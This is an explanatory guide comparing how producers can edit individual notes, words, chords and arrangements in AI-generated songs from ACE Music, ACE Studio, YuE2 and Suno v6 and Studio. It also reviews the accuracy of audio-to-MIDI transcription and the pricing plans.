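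For the bar above, such a plan could specify C major, four beats to the bar and 120 beats per minute, but not an E on the second beat. The user could change the key to C minor, but that would apply to the whole song, and the model could still write a different melody. "Chain of thought" is an accurate name for both this plan and Symbolic CoT, but it doesn't help a musician tell them apart, and only Symbolic CoT produces a score.

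In M-A-P's cover test, the search software's top result was correct for 2.4% of ACE-Step 1.5's covers, compared with 71.3% of YuE2's. ACE-Step 1.5 worked from compressed audio of the original song, without a score. It might have kept more of the tune with settings other than those the researchers chose, though the gap is very large.

ACE-Step 1.5 can "repaint" a selected stretch of audio, regenerating that part of the recording and leaving the rest alone. A producer could use this to replace a single wrong note, but can't choose the new one. YuE2 lets the producer choose the note, but it generates a new recording of the whole song.

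A system would come much closer to note-level editing if the producer could change the score and the model then regenerated only the affected bars to match the surrounding audio. YuE2's published editing method doesn't do this.

### Letting a language model edit the score

A language model can work on a song from its score without processing any sound, as Claude did for ACE's 88-bar medley of eight songs, averaging 11 bars each including transitions. The songs included 晴天 ("Sunny Day"), 童话 ("Fairy Tale") and 江南 ("Jiangnan"), according to 量子位.

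In a score, putting choruses from eight songs into one key takes simple arithmetic. If one chorus is in G and the medley is in C, every note in that chorus moves up five semitones or down seven. Matching its tempo means changing a single number. With recordings, a producer would have to change the speed and pitch of eight finished mixes, each with its own singer and drums, and then hide the joins.

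The medley doesn't show how well single-note editing works, because Claude wrote the whole score before there was any audio to preserve. 量子位 also doesn't measure how closely the recording matched the score or report how many attempts it took.

A more relevant example from M-A-P is *The Last Train*, a song that starts as Mandarin pop and ends as English jazz. A researcher described each change in ordinary language, and an agent revised the score, lyrics or style description. YuE2 then rendered the whole song again. In one revision, the agent added a saxophone interlude based on *Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star*.

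The published version has nine steps and fourteen recordings, which the team selected for the demonstration. The researcher compared the versions by ear, asked for corrections and picked the final version. A new singer or drum part matters little when turning a pop song into jazz, but much more to someone who liked the recording and wanted one note lowered.

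## How is a song edited with Suno v6 and Suno Studio?

Editing in Suno starts from a finished recording. Suno doesn't give users a score of a generated song, and it hasn't disclosed whether its models produce one internally. Chief product officer Jack Brody declined to tell a reporter specifics about how v6 works beyond the new training data, according to Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models*.

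v6 is a family of models, and the editing tools are separate software that Suno has built around it. Suno's *What's new in v6?* lists Extend, which continues a song, Cover, which remakes one in another style, and Replace Section, which regenerates one stretch. Suno Studio is a DAW that runs in a web browser. Pro subscribers can use v6 but not Studio, which requires the more expensive Premier plan, so they have no piano roll.

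### Describing a change in words

In Simple mode, the user refers to an existing song and types an instruction. v6 then selects a tool, such as Cover or Extend, according to Suno's *v6 FAQ*. One of Shulman's examples is "Change the chorus so it's sung by a gospel choir". Each generation normally makes two songs and costs 10 credits in total, and the FAQ lists no separate price for edits.

Suno promises to preserve the rest of the song, but that promise doesn't cover the chorus itself. A choir usually sings in harmony, so v6 has to add notes that the solo singer never sang. It might keep the original tune and drums or replace them, so a user who wants to keep the tune should probably ask for that explicitly.

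It is also unclear whether v6 leaves the verses' audio untouched or generates a close imitation. A producer could check by downloading both versions as WAV files, lining them up in a DAW and inverting one, which flips the sign of every value in the recording. When the two are played together, identical audio cancels out to silence, and anything still audible in the verses is a change. Suno's announcement doesn't include such a test.

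v6 can also change a single word. Shulman's example replaces "love" with "light", which is an easy case because both words have one syllable and the melody can stay the same. Replacing "love" with "sunlight" would need an extra note, or two syllables squeezed into the time of one. In ACE Studio the producer decides where the extra note goes. In Suno, v6 decides unless the user manages to describe it.

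This is still a big improvement on Suno's first section editor. In 2024, users had to replace at least 10 seconds at a time, according to Tom's Guide's *Suno just got a major upgrade*. That is five bars at 120 beats per minute, so users who corrected one word also got a new performance of the words around it. Suno hasn't said how much audio v6 regenerates around a changed word.

Suno's published examples change singers, words, instruments and styles, but none specifies a particular pitch. A user can type "sing 'light' a semitone lower", and v6 may sometimes get it right, but Suno doesn't list this among v6's capabilities. The user would have to judge the result by ear, since there is no list of notes to check.

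### Choosing the section by hand

Replace Section lets the user mark the stretch to regenerate. Jack Righteous' *Fix Just One Part of Your Song with Suno's Replace Tool*, a hobbyist's guide from before v6, gives the steps:

1. Open the song's menu and choose Edit, then Replace Section.
2. Drag across the waveform to select the part to change.
3. Edit the lyrics that appear beside it, if they need changing.
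4. Click Recreate Section and listen to the two versions.
5. Pick one and click Get Whole Song, which merges it with the rest.

The user sets where the edit starts and ends, whereas v6 sets this when it is given a written instruction. As with repainting in ACE-Step 1.5, the model determines the notes inside the selection. A user who wants an E flat has to try again until a version contains one, and every attempt may also change the notes on either side.

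Suno's Max Mode uses more credits than the standard mode. Suno recommends it for faithful covers, for songs longer than two minutes, and for keeping the vocals and style consistent throughout a track. This suggests that the standard mode is more likely to depart from the original or change the vocals and style partway through.

Older songs are also harder to edit because Suno has retired the models that made them. Any new section has to come from a v6 model, so if a producer replaces the second verse of a song from 2025, a different model has to match the original singer.

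### What Studio's piano roll can open

Suno added MIDI to Studio with version 2.0, released on 13 August 2026. Users can now import, record and edit notes on the same timeline as their audio. Phipps (2026), the product manager for Studio, writes in *Introducing Studio 2.0* that users had requested MIDI more than any other addition.

The piano roll can edit only the notes on MIDI tracks. It can't open a generated vocal, because the vocal is audio. In Suno's *Editing Clips in Studio*, double-clicking an audio clip opens a waveform, and double-clicking a MIDI clip opens the piano roll. The controls differ too:

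| | Audio clip, such as a generated vocal | MIDI clip |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Transposes the whole clip | Moves each note separately |
| Timing | Stretches the audio between markers | Moves or resizes each note |
| Loudness | One volume setting for the clip | A separate setting for each note |
| Tone | Formant knob | Settings of the instrument that plays the notes |

Formants are the resonances of the throat and mouth. Shifting them makes a singer sound larger or smaller without changing the tune.

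Suno advertises Studio with the words "Own every note", which is fair for a part that the user writes on a MIDI track but an exaggeration for a vocal that v6 generated.

There may be a crude way around the limit, though Suno's help pages don't describe it. Cmd+E splits a clip at the playhead, and the pitch control works on one clip at a time. A producer could separate the vocal from the other instruments, cut just before and after the wrong E, and transpose that piece down a semitone. The voice and the word would stay the same, but the cuts would interrupt any slide into or out of the note, and the producer might need short fades to hide them. The technique would probably work best on a note with a little silence on either side.

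Separating the vocal first is essential. Otherwise the same cut would also lower the guitar and drums for half a second.

### Writing and recording notes

To write a part from scratch, the user presses Shift+T and chooses MIDI to create a new track. According to Suno's *MIDI in Studio*, the user then selects a blank stretch of the track, clicks Add MIDI Clip and double-clicks the clip's header to open the piano roll. Double-clicking in the grid places a note, and dragging moves or resizes it, as in ACE Studio. Shift+Q quantizes the selected notes, which means it snaps them to the grid.

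Below the grid, each note has a stalk that sets its velocity, meaning how hard the player hits it. The user can highlight the rows that belong to the song's key.

Every new MIDI track comes with a wavetable synthesizer, which produces sound by moving through a table of very short waveforms. It can play basses, leads, pads and chords, using presets or sounds the user designs. It can't produce a singing voice, so a vocal melody on a MIDI track plays as a synth line until the user generates new audio from it.

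Users can also play notes in on a hardware keyboard, which connects through the browser without a driver. This doesn't work in Safari, and Suno recommends Chrome. To record, the user arms the track, presses Shift+R and plays. Suno's *Recording in Studio* describes an optional count-in of one, two or four bars. If the user records over a loop, Studio keeps each pass as a separate take, and the user can combine the best parts into a final version.

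A computer keyboard also works. In the usual layout, the A, D and G keys play the notes C, E and G, which form a C major chord. Pressing the E key instead of the D key lowers the note E to E flat, which makes the chord C minor.

The piano roll also supports pitch bend, which moves a note's pitch smoothly while it sounds. A producer can use it to make a synth slide from E down to E flat. Pitch bend affects only the MIDI part, so it can't reshape the slides in a generated vocal, whereas ACE Studio's pitch curves can do this for its own AI voices.

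### Turning a generated part into notes

A generated part has to become MIDI before the piano roll can open it. Suno's introduction to Studio 2.0 describes both halves of the process, from audio to notes and from notes back to audio. For one wrong note in a vocal, the steps would be:

1. Open the song in Studio, right-click its clip and choose Split Stems.
2. Mute the original clip, because the stems appear on new tracks and would otherwise play on top of it.
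3. Drag the vocal stem onto a MIDI track, and Studio transcribes it.
4. Open the new clip in the piano roll and lower the E to E flat.
5. Use the chat bar to generate an audio "cover" of the MIDI clip.

Studio has to estimate the notes in the third step, so the user should check the rest of the melody as well as the note they want to fix.

The last step creates a new vocal. Suno's help pages don't explain whether this step can keep the original singer's voice, or whether the conversion to notes keeps the lyrics. Unlike in ACE Studio, the user may have to enter the lyrics again, and the new voice may not sound like the original.

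In Suno's own examples, the user wants a different instrument, so losing the original performance doesn't matter. In one, a user sings a melody and turns it into a string orchestra. In another, chords from the synth become an acoustic guitar part.

Each generation produces two versions. Studio stacks them in what Suno calls take lanes, and the user can listen to each in place before choosing one for the timeline.

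### The chat bar and automation

The chat bar, which is still in beta, lets the user change a Studio project by typing requests. Suno's *Studio Chat* gives examples such as "make the drums punchier" and a request for three alternate takes of a section. A request like "make this louder" applies to the track or clip the user has selected. If a request is ambiguous, the chat bar offers options, such as having a bass line follow the kick drum or play at half speed. Cmd+Z undoes any change it makes.

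Suno's most useful feature for note editing is its ability to compose MIDI parts. If a producer asks for a bass line as MIDI, the notes are in the piano roll from the start, so the producer doesn't have to transcribe them and can change one without affecting the others. This is the closest Suno comes to ACE's approach of writing the notes first. It works for a bass or synth melody, but not for a lead vocal, because the built-in synth can't sing.

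Suno says the chat bar can make the same structural edits to tracks and clips that users make by hand. Suno's examples don't include changing one note in an existing MIDI clip. The chat bar may be able to do this, but dragging the note would usually be quicker than describing the change.

The chat bar can also build audio effects from a description, such as a tape sound with a wobble. Studio comes with seven effects, including reverb, delay and compression.

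Automation changes a setting over the course of a song. The user draws a curve for a track's volume, its left-right position, or an effect setting. A producer could bring the gospel choir in quietly and raise its volume over eight bars, or turn down one harsh word in a vocal that has its own track. Turning down one word is close to changing the loudness of a single note in an audio clip, but automation can't change a note's pitch, for example from E to E flat.

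### When generated parts miss the beat

Suno warns that new generations in Studio 2.0 sometimes fall slightly ahead of or behind the beat. Until it fixes this, it advises users to check every new part by soloing it (Shift+S) with the metronome on (Shift+C). Users still have to correct any timing errors they find. Dubspot's *Suno Studio 2.0 Adds MIDI, a Synth, and Unlimited Stem Export*, a first look based on the official pages, notes that Suno hasn't published how often these errors occur.

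An update on 8 October 2026 addressed at least part of the problem by making Studio better at detecting the first beat of a new clip, according to Suno's *Improvements to Studio* (2026). A clip may open with a breath or a few notes before the bar line, so Studio has to find beat 1 before it can place the clip on the grid. This is especially hard with unaccompanied singing, which has no drums to mark the beat. Suno says only that the update reduces the need for manual alignment, so users should still check the clip's position.

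The right correction depends on the timing error. If a whole clip starts 0.05 seconds late, sliding it left by that amount fixes it. Sliding isn't enough if the clip runs at 119 beats per minute in a project set to 120, because even with the first beat aligned, the part will be about 0.27 seconds late after 16 bars, which is more than half a beat.

To correct that kind of drift, users can stretch a clip by holding Shift and dragging, a feature added in the October update. They can also place warp markers on the waveform to move individual moments into time. In its help for Studio 1.2, Suno recommended warp markers for subtle corrections and suggested regenerating clips that needed extreme stretching. Regenerating may change the melody, so a user who likes the notes has a reason to try stretching first.

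The fault also matters to anyone converting the part to MIDI. If the grid lines are 0.125 seconds apart and a note is more than about 0.06 seconds late, quantizing will snap it to the wrong line. It's safer to align the audio before transcribing it.

### Exporting stems, multitracks and MIDI

Studio 2.0 exports the full song, a selected range or a multitrack with one file per track. Users can choose 32-bit WAV or MP3, and can also download individual stems as WAV files. These exports don't count towards the monthly download limits that Suno introduced in September. According to Dubspot, automation becomes part of the exported audio, so a producer who plans to mix elsewhere may want to turn it off first.

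That list doesn't include MIDI. You can upload MIDI files to Studio, but Suno's 2.0 help doesn't mention a way to save a MIDI clip as a file.

The earlier version of Studio did have MIDI export. According to Suno's *Exporting from Studio*, a help page from before Studio 2.0, users extract the stems, click the one they want and choose Get MIDI. Studio then analyses the audio and produces a standard MIDI file, which any DAW can open. This costs 10 credits per stem, as much as generating two new songs, so converting the vocals, drums, bass, guitar and keys would cost 50 credits.

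It is unclear whether the redesigned Studio still has Get MIDI. The index of Suno's *Studio 2.0* help articles has no page on exporting. Dubspot tells readers to export MIDI or stems if they want to use their own software instruments, but its table of Studio 2.0's exports lists only audio.

The documented way to get notes from a generated part in Studio 2.0 is to drag its audio onto a MIDI track. Suno doesn't state whether this costs credits. The old price for Get MIDI may not apply, because that feature produced a file to download, while dragging produces a clip inside the project. A subscriber can find out by comparing their credit balance before and after.

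Even if Get MIDI still works, its file would contain the original E, not the E flat that the producer wrote in the piano roll, because Get MIDI transcribes the stem's audio. The producer would have to repeat the correction in another DAW.

Studio also can't synchronise with another DAW or load VST or Audio Units plug-ins, so ACE Bridge won't run inside it. A producer who wants an ACE voice to sing a melody from Suno has to move files between the two programs.

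### Starting a song from a MIDI file

On 4 November 2026, Suno began accepting MIDI files as the starting point for a whole song. The user drags a file onto the Create page, or picks MIDI from the plus menu, and describes what Suno should do with it. This doesn't require Studio, so Pro subscribers can use it too.

The instruction sets how closely Suno should follow the MIDI file. According to Suno's *Start Songs with MIDI* (2026), a user can ask for the notes exactly as written or have Suno develop a short motif into something new. In one example, the instruction is to turn an old synth line into a string quartet and keep the file's notes and chord progressions unchanged.

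Suno calls a MIDI file a much more precise starting point than any other it offers. In principle it is, because the file stores each pitch as a number, such as 64 for E and 63 for the E flat just below it. From a recording of someone humming, the model has to infer whether a slightly flat E was meant as an E flat.

At launch, however, the feature worked only in Simple mode with v6-wild. That model is an odd choice for following notes exactly, because Suno describes it as less predictable and recommends the standard v6 to users who know what they want. Suno plans to expand the feature.

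"Exactly" can also be impossible to satisfy, since a string quartet playing a ten-note piano chord will normally leave out some notes. Another of Suno's examples turns a MIDI file into a gospel choir with piano, without specifying the choir's lyrics. MIDI files can carry lyrics, but the announcement doesn't say whether Suno reads them.

The announcement gives no accuracy figures, and there don't seem to be any independent tests yet. A test could compare recordings with their scores, as M-A-P did for YuE2, but M-A-P's results don't indicate how well v6-wild would do.

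A Premier subscriber can roughly check the generated song in Studio by putting it on one track and the original MIDI file on another. Once the two are in time and at the same pitch, the synth playing the MIDI file should clash with the song wherever v6-wild changed a note. This would catch a wrong note in the melody fairly easily, but might miss one in the middle of a thick chord.

If the check turns up a wrong note in the recording, the file can't help much because it already has the correct note. The user can generate again with a stricter instruction, which produces two more songs, or keep the recording and try to repair the note as audio.

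## How accurate is MIDI that is transcribed from finished audio?

Accuracy depends mostly on how much is playing at once. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, current software scores about 98 for solo piano, between 67 and 83 for the lead vocal of a pop or rock song, and between 46 and 60 for all the instruments in a full mix.

Producers who convert audio to notes in Suno Studio or ACE Studio have to find and fix the software's mistakes, so those numbers matter to them.

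### From sound to notes

Many tools first split the song into stems, so fewer instruments overlap. The software then turns the audio into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. *A Distribution Matching Approach to Neural Piano Transcription with Optimal Transport* (Wei, Lalang and colleagues, 2026) describes a piano transcriber whose chart has one column, or frame, every 25 milliseconds and four rows per semitone.

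For each frame, a neural network estimates which pitches are starting and which are ending. One key press often produces several likely starts in neighbouring frames, so the software has to keep the strongest and drop the rest. Otherwise the piano roll fills up with very short repeated notes. Wei and colleagues reduced this problem by training the network with a penalty that depends on how late a guess is, whereas the usual method counts a guess that is one frame late as a complete miss. The resulting starts were much more sharply defined in time.

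Pairing each note's start with its end gives a list of notes timed in seconds. To show them in bars, the software also has to find the beat, and it can easily mistake 80 beats per minute for 160. If it switches between the two when the drums come in, two verses with the same rhythm look different on the page. *SheetSage2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares a new transcriber with an earlier beat tracker on 2,943 recordings. The earlier program made this kind of switch within a song in 17.3% of them, and the new transcriber did so in 0.5%.

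SheetSage2, which M-A-P also used for YuE2's covers, produces a lead sheet as ABC or MIDI. MuScriptor, released in July 2026 by the research lab Kyutai and the company Mirelo AI, is designed to transcribe every instrument. It generates notes directly from five seconds of audio at a time, much as a language model generates words (Rouard, Krause and colleagues, 2026, *MuScriptor*). A guitar part can therefore switch to another instrument's track from one five-second stretch to the next. Giving MuScriptor a list of the song's instruments helps prevent this.

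### The usual mistakes

Octave errors come from overtones. The E above middle C has an overtone at about 659 Hz, the pitch of the next E up, so the software may write the higher note by mistake. The original SheetSage mixed octaves in 35% of the instrumental passages that Jiang and colleagues tested, and SheetSage2 did so in 12%. These errors are easy to spot in a piano roll because one note sits far above or below its neighbours.

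Overtones, reverb and other instruments can also add false notes to the MIDI. *Phase-Based Onset Enhancement for Piano Transcription in Ensemble Settings* (2026) tested a solo-piano model on trios. The model found most of the piano's notes but added many false ones, probably because it transcribed the other instruments as piano. Transcription can also miss quiet notes when a louder instrument covers them completely.

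Note lengths are harder to estimate than start times. A piano's sustain pedal keeps a string sounding after the player releases the key, and reverb blurs the end of almost any note.

When a singer slides from D up to E, the pitch passes through E flat, and the software could transcribe the slide as one, two or three notes. Even a sensible transcription may lose the slide itself. SheetSage2 also assigns every pitch to one of the twelve equal semitones, so a blue note sung between E flat and E is transcribed as one or the other.

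### What the score counts

In the standard test, a note is correct if its pitch matches and it starts within 50 milliseconds of the true start. Suppose a song has 100 notes and the software outputs 90, of which 80 are correct:

precision = 80 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.89

recall = 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80

F1 = (2 × 80) ÷ (90 + 100) = 160 ÷ 190 ≈ 0.84

Precision is the share of the transcribed notes that are correct, and recall is the share of the true notes that the software found. F1 combines the two, so a program can't score well by writing down only the few easiest notes or every possible note. Papers usually multiply F1 by 100, so this score would be written as 84.

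The same F1 score of 84 can mean different amounts of editing. The file has 10 wrong notes and is missing 20 true ones. If each wrong note is a true one at the wrong pitch, the producer moves those 10 and adds the other 10, for 20 edits. If all 10 are spurious, the producer deletes them and adds 20, for 30 edits. Finding the mistakes may take longer than fixing them, and F1 doesn't measure the time spent finding them.

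At 120 beats per minute, the 50-millisecond tolerance is a tenth of a beat, so a note within it will snap to the right line on a sixteenth-note grid. But a transcription can be scored as correct and still have the wrong rhythm. SheetSage2 places every note on a sixteenth-note grid, so it can only approximate triplets, and each misplaced triplet note is off by a twelfth of a beat. The note still counts as correct at 120 beats per minute, where the error is 42 milliseconds, but not at 90, where it is 56.

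A stricter version of the test also requires the note's end to fall within 50 milliseconds or 20% of the note's length, whichever is larger.

| Music | F1, pitch and start | F1, with the end too |
|---|---|---|
| Solo piano (MAESTRO) | 98.4 | 90.8 |
| Piano within a trio | 94.7 | 83.9 |
| Lead vocal, 100 pop songs (RWC-Pop) | 82.5, ignoring octaves | Not tested |
| Lead vocal, 200 rock songs (Rock Corpus) | 67.1, ignoring octaves | Not tested |
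| Full mix, MuScriptor's own 372 tracks | 60.4 | 49.0 |
| Full mix, RWC-Pop | 46.1 | 25.6 |

### Piano

The solo piano scores are from Wei and colleagues. Transkun, an existing model, almost matched their model on note starts (98.3) and did better when note ends also counted (93.5). They suspect Transkun did better there because their own model doesn't detect the pedal.

Piano transcription models have unusually good training data. The MAESTRO dataset contains over 200 hours of recordings from an international piano competition, with precisely matched MIDI. Automatic piano transcriptions are reliable enough for large-scale research, according to *An audio-to-analysis pipeline with certified transcription for information-theoretic profiling* (2026), which mentions a collection of about 800,000 of them.

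A piano part in a generated song is more like the piano in the trio than a solo recital. The 94.7 for the trio comes from a model trained to handle the presence of other instruments, and it drops to 82.8 when the end and loudness of each note must also be correct.

### Vocals

SheetSage2's vocal scores are much higher than the original SheetSage's, which were 62.7 on the pop songs and 49.2 on the rock songs, but its transcriptions still need a lot of fixing. If a pop song has 300 vocal notes and SheetSage2 outputs 300, about 50 of them will be wrong. The real number is probably higher, because this test counts a note as correct even if its octave or length is wrong.

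The rock score may slightly understate the software's accuracy. Six of the 200 songs have no sung notes in the reference list, so they automatically score zero. Leaving them out raises the average to about 69. According to M-A-P, the reference also places notes by their position in the bar. If a singer comes in well behind the beat, a transcription that gets the timing right could lose points.

SheetSage2 works from the full mix, while ACE Studio and Suno Studio separate the vocal first. Separating the vocal doesn't guarantee a better result. *Improved melody and lead sheet transcription by leveraging generative pre-training* (Donahue, Thickstun and Liang, 2022) reports a score of only 34 for isolating the vocal and then transcribing it. The tools have changed a lot since then, so this is weak evidence about today's products. There don't seem to be any published scores for ACE's or Suno's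 converters. Jiang and Yuan both list ACE Studio as an affiliation, but it is unclear whether Vocal to MIDI uses SheetSage2.

SheetSage2 also estimates chords. It labels them correctly as major or minor for 84% to 90% of the playing time in two mostly pop and rock collections, and for 64.5% in a jazz collection. It can't write ninth chords, so a jazz arranger would have to add them by hand.

### Full mixes

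MuScriptor is a clear advance on earlier open models. On its own test set it scored 60.4, compared with 32.5 for YourMT3+, a well-known model from 2024. Most of the gain came from training on real recordings. After training only on synthesized MIDI files, MuScriptor scored 34.5. Adding 170,000 real recordings with matched notes raised the score to 54.4, and a final round of training on 300 carefully checked tracks raised it to 60.4.

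Rouard and colleagues took the 372 test tracks from the same collection as the training recordings. RWC-Pop, which neither model was trained on, is probably a better guide to MuScriptor's accuracy on new songs, and MuScriptor's lead there is smaller, at 46.1 against 36.1. If a song has 1,000 notes and MuScriptor outputs 1,000, about 460 will have the right pitch and start, and about 260 of those will also end in the right place. For a full arrangement, a producer might find it quicker to play some of the parts in again.

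The score of 60.4 leaves out one kind of mistake. MuScriptor can't write overlapping notes at the same pitch for the same instrument, such as those from two guitars playing in unison, so Rouard and colleagues removed the shorter note of each such pair from the test. With those notes put back, the score falls to 51.8.

Accuracy scores for choirs depend heavily on the measure used. On a set of choir recordings, MuScriptor scored only 14.4 for pitch and start time, but 80.7 on a measure of which pitches are sounding at each moment. Choir singers rarely all begin a note together, so even people find it hard to mark the exact start. If a producer transcribed the gospel choir from Suno's example, the notes might mostly have the right pitches but need their timing corrected.

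MuScriptor is free to try online, and users don't have to list the instruments first, according to its page on Hugging Face.

### Songs made by AI

None of these scores comes from tests on AI-generated songs. Such songs could be easier to transcribe because many keep a steady tempo, which suits SheetSage2, or harder if the generator blurs one instrument into another.

M-A-P's comparison of YuE2's recordings with their scores comes closest to testing transcription accuracy. Music experts corrected SheetSage2's transcriptions first, so the results don't show how accurate SheetSage2 was by itself.

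Synthetic singing also provides some indirect evidence. *MIDI-Informed Singing Accompaniment Generation in a Compositional Song Pipeline* (2026) used 200 examples to test a program that writes a backing track to fit a vocal. The backing matched the vocal's rhythm and key better when the program was given the MIDI file behind the singing than when it had to extract the notes from the audio.

ACE Studio users could test the accuracy of Vocal to MIDI themselves by rendering a vocal from notes they already have, transcribing the audio, and comparing the two sets of notes. Mixing the vocal with a backing track before transcribing it would make the test more like a finished song.

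### What a score written first avoids

ACE Music writes a score before it generates the audio, so it doesn't need to estimate the notes afterwards. The score contains the bar lines and puts each note in the right octave with its exact length, however quietly the singer performs it. A MIDI file made from the score would copy it exactly.

MIDI from the score wouldn't necessarily match the performance exactly. YuE2's melodies matched their scores closely but not perfectly, and ACE Music may do better or worse. If the score has an E and the singer sings an F, a producer who doubles the vocal with a synth using the score's MIDI will hear the two clash. A good transcription would have the F. A producer with both could compare them and listen to the places where they differ, which would be much quicker than checking every note.

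The limits of transcription can also affect scores that a model writes itself. YuE2 learned to write scores from SheetSage2's transcriptions of recordings, so its training examples had no true triplets or ninth chords. ABC notation can express both, but YuE2 probably won't write them often.

YuE2's scores also leave out the drums, so a producer who wants the drum part as MIDI still has to transcribe it from the recording. MuScriptor's drum transcription score on RWC-Pop is 42.1.

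## How do the two workflows compare on common editing jobs?

Suno is quicker for changing a word or rearranging a chorus in a finished song, because the user can type the request. ACE Studio is better for changing a melody note or moving a part into a DAW, if the part already exists as notes. It loses most of that advantage with songs downloaded from ACE Music, because they are audio.

For a user who has made a song with ACE Music or Suno v6 and likes almost all of it, the shortest routes are:

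| Job | ACE | Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Change one sung note | Convert the vocal to notes in ACE Studio, move the note, render a new vocal | Separate the vocal in Studio, cut out the note and transpose it (inferred) |
| Replace one chord throughout a verse | Separate the parts, then write new ones in ACE Studio (inferred) | Separate the parts, write the chords as MIDI in Studio, generate audio from them (inferred) |
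| Correct one sung word | Convert the vocal to notes, retype the word, render a new vocal | Type an instruction |
| Rearrange the chorus | Separate the vocal, then generate or write new parts around it in ACE Studio (inferred) | Type an instruction |
| Continue in a DAW | Convert the vocal and export it as MIDI, with the backing as audio | Export stems as audio |

"Inferred" means that the tools exist, but neither the documentation nor a published test shows them doing that job. The other routes come from the companies' own instructions and examples, and no one seems to have independently tested them on songs from ACE Music or Suno v6.

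### One note of the chorus melody

Suppose the singer holds an E in the chorus and the user wants an E flat. ACE Studio lets the user set the exact pitch, but converting the vocal replaces the original singer with one of ACE Studio's own voices. If the user converts only the chorus, the singer changes when the chorus starts, so most users would have to convert the whole song.

The conversion also adds mistakes, so a user who wants to fix one wrong note may have to correct many others.

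Suno's cut-and-transpose method keeps the original singer and changes only that note, but the user has to smooth the joins by hand. They should also check that the separated vocal still sounds good, because stem splitting generally loses some audio quality, according to RouteNote, a music distribution company.

Pitch-correction software in a DAW is probably better than either route because it can lower one note of a separated vocal without replacing the singer. It works the same way on songs from either program, but a Suno Pro subscriber can download the vocal stem directly, while an ACE Music user has to download the song and separate the vocal first.

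An AI agent could also lower the note in ACE Music's score and regenerate the song. That would take the fewest steps, but nobody has published a test of a single-note edit. If ACE Music works like YuE2, it would generate a new performance of the whole song.

A producer who writes the vocal in ACE Studio from the start avoids all of these problems. 硅星人 describes correcting a note that sounds wrong and hearing the result immediately.

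### One chord throughout a verse

The amount of work depends on which chord replaces which. To replace C major (C, E, G) with A minor (A, C, E), the user changes every G to an A, and usually changes the bass, which tends to play the note the chord is named after. A sung C or E still fits the new chord. Changing C major to C minor replaces E with E flat, so the user also has to edit the vocal wherever the singer sings an E.

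In Suno Studio, users can keep the original vocal and drums, mute the bass, guitar and keyboards, and build new parts from MIDI. According to Suno, they can play a chord on Studio's on-screen keyboard and drag it onto the timeline as a MIDI clip. They can then use the chat bar to turn the clip into, for example, a guitar part. Suno's *What's New* reports that an update made the generated audio follow the MIDI more accurately, but gives no figures.

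ACE Studio allows much the same approach with its AI instruments. Its advantage is that the new parts remain notes, so the user can change a chord again later and render the same instrument. Suno has to generate new audio after each change to the MIDI. In both programs, the user has to make the new verse sound like the same band as the chorus.

A user could also enter the new chords in ACE Music's custom mode and regenerate the song. They would also have to enter the melody to have a chance of keeping the tune, and the performance would still be new.

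Typing "use A minor instead of C major in the verse" into Suno would be the easiest method, if it works. Shulman writes that v6 understands more of the language musicians use, but none of his examples includes a chord name. A normal generation uses only 10 credits, so a user could try it before splitting the song into stems.

### One sung word

Suno has the shorter route here because the user only has to type the change. A bad attempt uses credits, but edits leave the original song unchanged, according to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*.

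The new word may not join smoothly with the words around it. If the user regenerates the line in Suno's song editor, they can drag the boundary between the old and new audio to adjust the transition. Suno's *How to Use* describes this control, but the guide dates from 2025, before v6.

If the vocal already exists as notes, retyping a word in ACE Studio is just as quick and keeps the same singer and melody. The user only has to watch the number of syllables, because ACE Studio allows one syllable per note and spreads a longer word over the following notes. For example, "sunlight" would need one more note than "love".

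To correct one word in a song downloaded from ACE Music, the user would have to convert the vocal and accept a new singer. Generating the song again with corrected lyrics is simpler, but changes even more of the song.

If the lyrics are correct but a word is mispronounced, the user can fix the individual speech sounds in ACE Studio. In Suno, they would probably have to regenerate the line until the pronunciation is right.

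### A new arrangement for the chorus

In Suno's gospel choir example, the user does this job with one sentence. If the user wants to keep the original lead vocal, they can separate it in Studio and generate new accompaniment for the chorus only. They still have to check the timing of the new parts and balance the volume where the verse meets the chorus.

ACE Studio takes longer but gives the user more control over each part. It can generate a vocal or an instrument to match any passage the user selects and use AI to rework part of a recording, according to 硅星人. An arranger who has written string parts can import them and assign them to a violin and a cello. ACE Studio's Unison mode can then make the strings sound fuller, with controls for each instrument's volume, timing and stereo width.

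These differences matter most when something is wrong with the new chorus. If the cello plays an E that should be an E flat, the ACE Studio user drags the note down and renders the cello again. If a singer in Suno's choir makes the same mistake, the user has to find that voice among several others, which is harder than fixing a solo vocal.

Suno is therefore the better choice for someone who wants to hear how the chorus would sound with a choir, a string section or a dance beat. ACE Studio suits an arranger who already knows which notes each instrument should play.

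### Continuing with the producer's own instruments

A producer who wants to play a song's piano part on their own virtual piano needs the notes. ACE Studio can export any part that exists as notes. In a song from ACE Music, only the vocal melody can be exported this way, and only after the user has converted it to notes. The producer has to transcribe the backing, including the piano, or play it in again.

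Suno Studio's multitracks and stems are audio, at 48 kHz according to RouteNote's *Suno Studio 2.0 Launches With MIDI Support*. They work well for parts the producer wants to keep as they are, such as the vocal. To replace the bass, the producer can mute its stem and play a new part on their own instrument. To keep the generated bass line but play it on that instrument, they need to transcribe it.

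Because Suno doesn't document a MIDI export for Studio 2.0, writing new parts in the DAW first is safer. The producer can save a part as a MIDI file, import it into Studio, generate audio from it and bring the audio back to the DAW. The notes stay in the DAW, where the producer can change them or give them to another instrument. After each change, though, Suno has to generate the audio again, and the performance may differ. Each step is possible according to Suno's documentation, but no published test shows the whole process.

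### Plans, downloads and commercial use

ACE sells ACE Music and ACE Studio separately, while Suno Studio comes with Suno's Premier plan. Prices in brackets are the monthly equivalent of the annual price.

| Plan | Price per month | Songs | Downloads | Stems | MIDI | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE Music free | $0 | 10 a day | No | No downloads | No export confirmed | No |
| ACE Music Creator | $9.90 ($7.90) | 500 a month | Yes | Not reported | No export confirmed | Yes |
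| ACE Studio Artist | ($16.58) | Not a song plan | Audio export | One per track | Import and export | Royalty-free voices |
| Suno Free | $0 | 10 a day | 7 in total | No | No | No |
| Suno Pro | $10 ($8) | 500 a month | 20 a month | Yes | Can start a song from a file | Yes |
| Suno Premier | $30 ($24) | 2,000 a month | 60 a month, unlimited from Studio | Yes | Same as Pro, plus the piano roll | Yes |

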